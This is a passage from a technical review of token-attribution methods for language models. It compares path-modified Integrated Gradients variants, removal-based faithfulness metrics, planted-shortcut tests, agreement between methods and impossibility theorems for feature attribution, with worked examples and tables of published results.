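2. Choose one of them as the anchor. The MaxCount version takes the word with the most coordinates between those of w and w′. The Greedy version takes the word that needs the smallest correction in step 3.
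3. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between w and w′. Replace each of the others with a value 1/m of the way from w to w′, where m is the number of points.
4. Save the corrected point, and repeat from the anchor until the path has m points.
5. Compute the gradient at each point, multiply each coordinate by the distance to the next point, and add up the products.

Suppose w = (4, 2), w′ = (0, 0), m = 10 and the anchor is (3, 5). The first coordinate stays at 3. The second is outside the range from 0 to 2, so it becomes 1.8. The corrected point (3, 1.8) is 3.2 away from the anchor but only about 1 away from the original word, so the correction can undo much of the benefit of searching for a nearby word. Because the correction treats each coordinate separately, rotating the axes of the embedding space can also change the path and even the summed token scores, which doesn't happen with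 a straight line.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify the sentiment of reviews from SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. On SST2, the MaxCount points were 34 to 43 percent closer to the nearest real word than IG's were, but they were still not words. Hiding the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered DistilBERT's log-probability for the predicted class by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for IG. By their count, the method outperformed IG in every combination of model and dataset except RoBERTa on IMDB. Aghababaei and colleagues left the method out of their own study because it had shown no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

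Closeness to words may not explain the gains. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the fall for DistilBERT on IMDB was 0.83, compared with 0.45 for IG and 0.88 for the best version of their method. Random anchors therefore gave about 90 percent of the improvement without any search for neighbours. People also ranked the method's explanations above IG's on 50 sentences from each of two datasets, but they judged how well the highlighted words justified the prediction, which isn't evidence of how the model reached it.

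The exact integral along the bent path still satisfies completeness. In practice, adding points widens the completeness gap, because each extra point extends the path to another word instead of subdividing the existing path. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between consecutive points, and three rounds of this reduced the average gap on SST2 from 4.9 to 1.9 percent. The fall in log-probability also shrank, from 1.26 to 1.18, so the more accurate integral did slightly worse on the test.

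### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Discretized IG still moves every word at once, so a path of near-words can form sentences with quite a different meaning from the original. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard instead moves one word at a time:

1. Replace word i with the mask token and keep the rest of the sentence.
2. Run IG along the straight line from this sentence to the original, and add up the coordinate scores of word i.
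3. Restore the word and do the same for the next one.
4. Divide all the scores by their norm.

Every step of the path now keeps the context intact. But completeness applies to each word separately, so before the division in step 4,

score of word i = f(x) − f(x with word i masked).

Two runs of the model give this number exactly, without gradients. Sequential IG is therefore a slow approximation to masking one word at a time, and the blended embeddings don't affect the exact score. For a 25-word sentence, Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes, whereas masking each word in turn takes 26 forward passes. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card.

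The method also has the same faults as deleting one word at a time, so even before scaling, its scores don't generally add up to the full difference in output. Enguehard says it also fails the symmetry axiom, but the example given doesn't show this. If two identical words have interchangeable roles, masking either one gives the same output, so their scores are equal.

Enguehard's comparison of references is more informative than the new method. It repeats Sanyal and Ren's experiment with padding and with the mask as reference. These are the falls in log-probability on SST2 after hiding the top fifth of the words:

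| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.95 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Discretized IG | 1.22 | 1.69 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sequential IG | 1.99 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

Discretized IG scores better than IG on this measure in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset when the reference is padding, but IG scores better in all nine when the reference is the mask. For these models, choosing a better reference improved IG more than steering its path toward real words did, which undermines the case for Discretized IG.

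The padding and mask columns aren't perfectly comparable. Gradient times input uses neither token, but its results also differ between the columns, so the test itself must have changed, perhaps because it hides words with the same token that serves as the baseline. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, and Sequential IG does best in them. However, it scores words by masking them, which gives it an advantage in a test that hides words.

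### Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that a path that steps from word to neighbouring word can stray far from both endpoints and have unevenly spaced points. Their method marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds the words nearest to each point, and picks an anchor among them with Sanyal and Ren's Greedy or MaxCount rule. It then corrects the anchor's coordinates and sums the gradients as before. The method uses the mask token as its reference.

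On SST2, the paper reports a fall of 1.65 for DistilBERT, against 1.23 for Discretized IG and 0.95 for IG. But its IG results for SST2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding as the reference, so the comparison changes both the path and the reference. With the mask as reference, Enguehard's plain IG reached 1.96 on the same model and dataset. The two experiments may differ in other details, but the paper gives no good reason to attribute its gain over IG to the path. The gains were much smaller in a test of BERT on 950 questions, where hiding the top-ranked half of the tokens lowered the prediction for the start of the answer by 0.742, compared with 0.732 for IG.

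Sinha Roy and Kundu state that the method satisfies completeness, which is true of the exact integral. In their experiments, however, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the output difference ranged from 15 to 31 percent of that difference. The median gap for Discretized IG there was 30 to 110 percent, although Sanyal and Ren aimed for 5 percent. Even without this error, the published scores wouldn't add up to the output difference, because the last step divides them by their norm, as in Sequential IG.

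### Paths chosen by the model's predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose the path in the space of output distributions instead of the input space. The path starts at the model's prediction for the input and moves toward a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. It follows the shortest route under a standard measure of distance between distributions, which is an arc between the square roots of the probabilities. For example, the midpoint between 98/2 and 50/50 on this path is 80/20, whereas the ordinary average is 74/26.

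The algorithm then looks for inputs that produce these predictions:

1. Divide the arc into a series of target distributions.
2. Starting at the real input, change it so that the prediction moves toward the next target.
3. Limit each step's size, both in the prediction and in the input, and penalize jagged changes to the image.
4. Repeat until the targets run out, and integrate the gradient of the chosen class's logit along the inputs visited.

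Apart from numerical error, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and its output at the last input the search reached. The prediction at that last input may not be uniform, so a small completeness gap doesn't mean that the search succeeded. Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method on six image classifiers. On five of them, it beat ten existing methods on a measure of whether attribution sizes track the model's confidence. It scored 0.597 on ResNet-18, for example, compared with 0.443 for IG.

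The FRInGe paper says that uses beyond these image models need separate validation, and applying the method to text would take more than validation. The search moves freely through the input space, so on a language model it could end at embeddings even further from real tokens than IG's blends. The penalty on jagged images also has no obvious counterpart for token embeddings. FRInGe removes the need to choose a reference input, but it doesn't address inputs that correspond to no text.

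### What completeness leaves open

Completeness holds for any path with fixed ends, provided the output doesn't jump, so the bent and straight paths can all satisfy it. Even a path through random noise would produce scores with the right total. A small gap therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the gradients were worth adding up. A large gap isn't conclusive either. On OLMoE, Nguyen found only weak correlations (−0.26 and −0.22) between the gap and how well the token rankings did in two removal tests.

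Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, object that completeness lets large positive and negative scores cancel. They propose a further axiom, that the absolute scores must add up to the absolute difference in output:

|a₁| + … + |aₙ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Geodesic IG follows the path that avoids steep gradients as far as possible. Its developers claim that such paths satisfy the axiom. They tested the method on a toy problem with two features and on photographs.

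The axiom is a poor fit for text because, together with completeness, it rules out scores of opposite sign, and "not" and "good" push a sentiment score in opposite directions. No choice of path can guarantee that the axiom holds. For f = x₁ − x₂, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1), every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1.

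A better answer to the objection is to compute the scores without interpolated embeddings, as the baseline Shapley value does by adding whole tokens. Unlike the scores of Sequential IG, its scores add up to the full difference in the model's output between input and reference, even when estimated from a few orders of adding the tokens. For a 25-word sentence, the compute IG uses for 50 forward and 50 backward passes would be enough for at least three orders. That is too few for precise scores, but every run uses a sequence of real tokens if the reference is made of tokens.

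## Tests of these methods on language models

Completeness isn't enough to determine which token scores to trust, and nobody knows the true scores for a trained language model, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They remove the tokens that a method ranks highest, train the model on data containing a known rule, compare methods with each other, or use the scores for a practical task. Which method performs best often depends on the assumptions behind the test.

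### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

Removal metrics assume that the output changes a lot when the model loses the tokens that mattered most. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x, and let S be the tokens with the highest scores, often the top 20 percent. The three usual metrics are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without S),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(S alone),

log-odds = log p(x without S) − log p(x).

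Better attributions give higher comprehensiveness, lower sufficiency and more negative log-odds. The name "log-odds" is misleading, because the formula compares log-probabilities. The metric is the fall in log-probability used in the tests of modified paths, with the sign reversed.

For example, take the sentiment scores from the "not very good" game and let the probability of "negative" be σ(−v), where v is the score. The full phrase scores −1, so p = 0.73. If S contains only one token, the metrics depend on which one the method ranks first:

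| Top-ranked token | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.68 | 0 | −2.74 |
| very | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| good | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |

"Not" is best on all three metrics and also has the largest Shapley value. But the metrics check very little of the explanation. They would be the same if the score of "not" were −100 instead of −2.5, and they don't use the scores of the other two tokens.

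Other tests remove tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plot the probability after each removal. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so the area under the curve is small. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore treats a smaller area as better. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* describes a larger area under the same kind of curve as better, which would make sense only for the area above the curve.

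A text with many gaps is also unlike normal text, so the probability may fall because the input is garbled. Removing random tokens as a comparison helps separate this effect from the loss of important words.

### The reference inside the test

A metric that removes tokens without shortening the text must replace them with something, so it has its own reference. The attribution-graph paper, for example, replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens.

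A method has an advantage if its reference matches the test's replacement. Recall the toy model that multiplies a number for each word, where "not good" has u = −1 and v = 1. The table gives the Integrated Gradients (IG) scores with two different filler tokens as the reference, and the change in output when the same filler replaces one word:

| Filler (u, v) | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Change from replacing "not" | Change from replacing "good" |
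|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.125 | −0.125 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.125 | −1.125 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

IG gives the top rank to the word whose replacement matters more when it uses the same filler as the test. In both cases where the fillers differ, it ranks the wrong word first, even though its scores contain no error.

Occlusion, which scores tokens by replacing them one at a time, has an even bigger advantage. When S contains one token and the test uses the same replacement, occlusion on the predicted probability gives the best possible comprehensiveness by definition.

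The results in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* show how hard it is to tell a better explanation from a matching reference. These are the figures for DistilBERT on the SST2 film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, padding | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.489 | 0.271 |
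| GradientSHAP | 0.191 | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.258 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.151 |

Gradient times input uses neither token as a reference, and its results are the same in both cases, so these two metrics probably replaced the removed words with the same token each time. Using the mask as the reference therefore seems to have improved the other methods' scores. But Enguehard doesn't name the token that replaced the removed words. If it was also the mask, some of the improvement could come from using the same token for the reference and the test.

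IG scored better on comprehensiveness than GradientSHAP, which scored better than DeepLIFT, for all three models, all three datasets and both references. If Enguehard ran GradientSHAP with a single reference, sampling error or added noise would explain why it did worse than IG.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid replacing tokens by training a model in which they know the decisive ones. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, first released in 2021 and revised in 2022, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues proceed as follows:

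1. Choose a rule. In the simplest, one of two new tokens indicates the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is present. In the third, both label tokens appear and their order decides the label.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which grows by 20 percent.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second one on the original data.
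4. Test both on texts whose labels follow the rule. The first model should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
5. Compute token scores for the first model, and measure precision, the share of the decisive tokens that appear at the top of the ranking.

The models passed the check in step 4, with average accuracies above 99.9 percent for those trained on the mixed data and 50 percent for the others. The researchers used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They tested each rule on two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. Averaged over the nine combinations, the precision was:

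| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, replacing words with the unknown token | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IG, mask reference | 0.65 | not tested |
| IG, unknown-token reference | not tested | 0.84 |
| IG, zero reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, padding reference | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The IG figures are for logits. On BERT, explaining the probability instead lowered IG's precision with the mask from 0.65 to 0.46. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking its length had an even larger effect, reducing precision on BERT from 0.98 to about 0.4.

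With a zero reference, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is probably because BERT normalizes each token's vector before the first attention layer. If the path scales the whole vector, including its position encoding, the normalized vector stays the same except very close to zero. The output is therefore constant along almost the entire path, and the gradient at αx is 1/α times the gradient at x. Averaging over 100 steps multiplies every gradient-times-input score by about 5.2, and 1,000 steps multiply it by about 7.5, so the ranking doesn't change. Neither number of steps would capture the change in output next to zero, so the poor result may be weak evidence about accurately computed IG.

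The test also favours unsigned scores. It ranks signed scores from the most positive down, so a method misses one token of a decisive pair if it gives that token a large negative score. The gradient's length can rank both tokens at the top. This bias can't explain IG's misses on the single-token rule, where its precision with the mask was between 0.69 and 0.99. The result is good evidence for using the gradient's length to find simple shortcuts in BERT, but not for treating it as a share of the output.

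### Agreement between methods

The same paper shows how far methods can disagree on one review. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from IG. Some researchers have treated disagreement with established methods as evidence against a new method.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured agreement on five classification datasets, with 500 texts from each. They used Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The results for SST2 were:

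| Methods compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and GradientSHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

A tau of 0.05 means that two methods put only about 52.5 percent of token pairs in the same order. Across all five datasets, agreement between LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP methods averaged 0.43 on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. Agreement was lower for tasks that compare two sentences than for tasks with one text. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also suggests, from tests on criminal-justice and credit data, that disagreement may grow with model complexity.

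Some of the disagreement may come from numerical error. Neely and colleagues used padding as the reference where a method needed one. If GradientSHAP used only padding as its reference, it should match IG given enough draws, so a tau of 0.50 would reflect error in one or both calculations.

Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is not a test of their quality. A ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, neither is clearly more important. Agreement also doesn't show that methods are right. Zero-reference IG and gradient times input had identical precision on BERT, and both missed more than half of the planted tokens.

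### Newer tests on generative models

These older studies used small classifiers. Tests on generative models still give conflicting rankings, and the differences in computing time are clearer than the differences in quality. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measured the time per film review on Llama-3.1-8B and a form of sufficiency on the 70-billion-parameter version. For this sufficiency score, higher is better:

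| Method | Seconds per review, 8B | Sufficiency score, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 6.45 | 0.745 |
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.735 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.721 |
| The paper's own method | 0.32 | 0.715 |
| Random scores | not given | 0.707 |
| Gradient alone (saliency) | 0.63 | 0.704 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.698 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 0.694 |

The "soft" metric randomly blanks out parts of each token's embedding, keeping more of the embedding for tokens with high scores. Earlier soft metrics gave better results to methods whose scores were larger on average, because larger scores kept more of the text. The 2026 version controls the amount kept. IG ranks first, but it takes about 20 times as long as attention weights, which do almost as well. DeepLIFT and gradient times input do worse than random scores. The methods' results span only 0.05, so the ranking might easily change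 on other texts.

*Noiser* (2025), which introduces a method based on adding noise to embeddings, puts attention near the bottom. On the dataset LongRA it reports average faithfulness scores for six generative models. But eight of the ten methods have scores for Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B that are identical to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out both Gemma models changes the order:

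| Method | Average of six models | Average without Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 5.07 | 4.99 |
| Occlusion | 3.01 | 2.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.58 | 2.49 |
| Gradient times input | 2.40 | 2.31 |
| IG | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| Sequential IG | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.47 | 0.83 |

IG moves from fifth place to third, just behind occlusion. Sequential IG is well below ordinary IG here, although it did best in most of its inventor's tests on BERT-type classifiers.

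New methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. Noiser ranks first in its own comparison, *HETA* leads on all five of its additional removal metrics, and the attribution graphs improve on the scores they start from in all 40 comparisons. The soft-metric paper is more convincing because it reports a result in which its own method does worse than IG and attention.

Direct comparisons with Shapley values are rarer because they take many model runs. Naudot and colleagues made one, but it didn't include gradient-based methods. It used cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores, so a method that halved every Shapley value would get a perfect result even though its scores would no longer add up to the correct total.

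Ablating a model's internal features instead of its input tokens can avoid the need to choose a replacement token. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and IG on features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. The test sets a feature to zero, converts the features back into activations, and measures the change in a logit difference. Zero is a sensible reference because it means the feature is inactive.

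But the attributions explain a separate classifier, or probe, trained on those features, whereas the ablation measures the language model's output. A feature could matter to the probe without affecting the logits, so a mismatch wouldn't necessarily show that SHAP or IG had explained the probe badly. The study does include a useful check on the code, since SHAP and IG should give identical rankings for a linear probe.

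### Choosing tokens for steering

Researchers can also judge attributions by whether they help with another task. *GrAInS* uses IG to choose the tokens from which it builds a steering vector, a set of numbers that it adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour:

1. Take a question with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and explain the difference between their log-probabilities.
2. Score the tokens of the question with 5-step IG.
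3. Replace the three most positive tokens with the reference and record how the activations change. Do the same for the three most negative tokens.
4. Find the main direction of each kind of change over 50 examples, and subtract the negative direction from the positive one.
5. Add the result to the activations while the model generates text.

The paper compares four ways of choosing the tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context:

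| Token choice | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random tokens | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

IG beats random tokens by almost 7 points on average, which is good evidence that its scores contain useful information. It beats SmoothGrad by only 1.6 points, and SmoothGrad does slightly better on FaithEval. Random tokens still give more than a quarter of IG's improvement, so part of the benefit comes from the rest of the procedure. The unsteered model's Toxigen result is 48.10 here but 51.19 in the paper's main results. Using the higher figure would reduce IG's gain on that test from 12.8 to 9.8 points.

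The comparison with the plain gradient in *GrAInS* may be unfair, because the method needs positive and negative scores and so presumably adds up the gradient's coordinates. Averaging the coordinates, which is similar, did badly in the planted-shortcut tests. *GrAInS* doesn't test gradient times input or occlusion, and it rules out SHAP because SHAP needs too many model runs. The whole IG procedure took about 96 seconds for 50 TruthfulQA questions on one graphics card.

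In a separate check on Llama and Qwen, removing the tokens with the most positive scores weakened the preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most negative scores strengthened it. The signs of the scores were therefore as expected, at least for these tokens.

### The impossibility theorem

Even attributions that do well in such tests may not support the conclusions that people draw from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to IG, expected gradients and SHAP. A journal version appeared in 2024. The theorem has five premises:

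1. The method is complete.
2. It is linear in a weak sense. If the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The question is how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance from its actual value. The references include values outside this range.
4. The class of possible models is rich. It includes models with any behaviour of interest within the range, continued by straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
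5. The user sees only the attributions for one input, and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

Suppose the user wants to know whether raising the feature raises the output. By the theorem, the guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers and the guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Completeness and linearity then force the feature's score to be f(x) − f(x′), whatever happens in between. With an input of 1 and a reference of 0, consider three models:

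| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Model A is a straight line. Model B rises to 2.2 at 0.8 and then falls, so it has the same score as A but the opposite behaviour near the input, which is 1. Model C is identical to A near the input but starts higher, and its score has the opposite sign. DeepLIFT isn't strictly covered because its scores depend on how the network is built, but it gives the same three scores if the network has only this input.

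In these models, the score is exactly the difference from the reference, and the theorem doesn't show that scores are random or fail to describe that difference. If the user wants to know what happens when a word is removed, and the reference represents the word's absence, premise 3 doesn't hold. Interactions can still mislead the user, as in the saturated network, where each input scores ½ but deleting either one alone changes nothing.

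The warning applies more directly to replacing one word with another. A positive score for "good", measured against a padding token, doesn't guarantee that replacing it with "excellent" would raise the output further. The proof assumes continuous features, but according to Bilodeau and colleagues it also works for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

They also consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the references is between ½ and 1, the score and the local slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of the models. This is false as printed, but it holds if the references average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With n = 2 and a single reference of 0.8, the average of x² is 0.64, but the signs differ in only about 2 percent of models. With equal numbers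 of references at 0.8 and −0.8, which average zero, they differ in about 31 percent.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each, but no text. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost all the tests of whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising the feature would raise the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, which makes sense because they examine the area near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

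Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, interpret the theorem as a consequence of very general assumptions and object to the axioms themselves. They prove that, for a smooth model, any complete and linear method that gives zero to irrelevant features equals the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder. If the method also responds gradually to changes in the model, the number of features and the model's curvature limit the size of the remainder, but it can still be large. For f(x) = x², with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, the gradient term at the input is 2 and the remainder is −1, which is as large in magnitude as the correct score of 1. The result therefore doesn't show that IG is close to a single gradient on a language model.

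They propose to keep linearity, drop completeness, and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In their main example, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. A serious drawback is that a feature the model never uses can get a nonzero score. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ scores ½.

Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change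 between them. This result matters more for conclusions about a training method or a dataset than for explaining one fixed language model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. With continuous features, this can take many runs. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to check with over 90 percent sensitivity whether a small change to ten pixels affects the output. Many questions about a prompt need far fewer because they involve only a few edits. To find out whether "excellent" would change the answer, an analyst can replace the word and run the model again.
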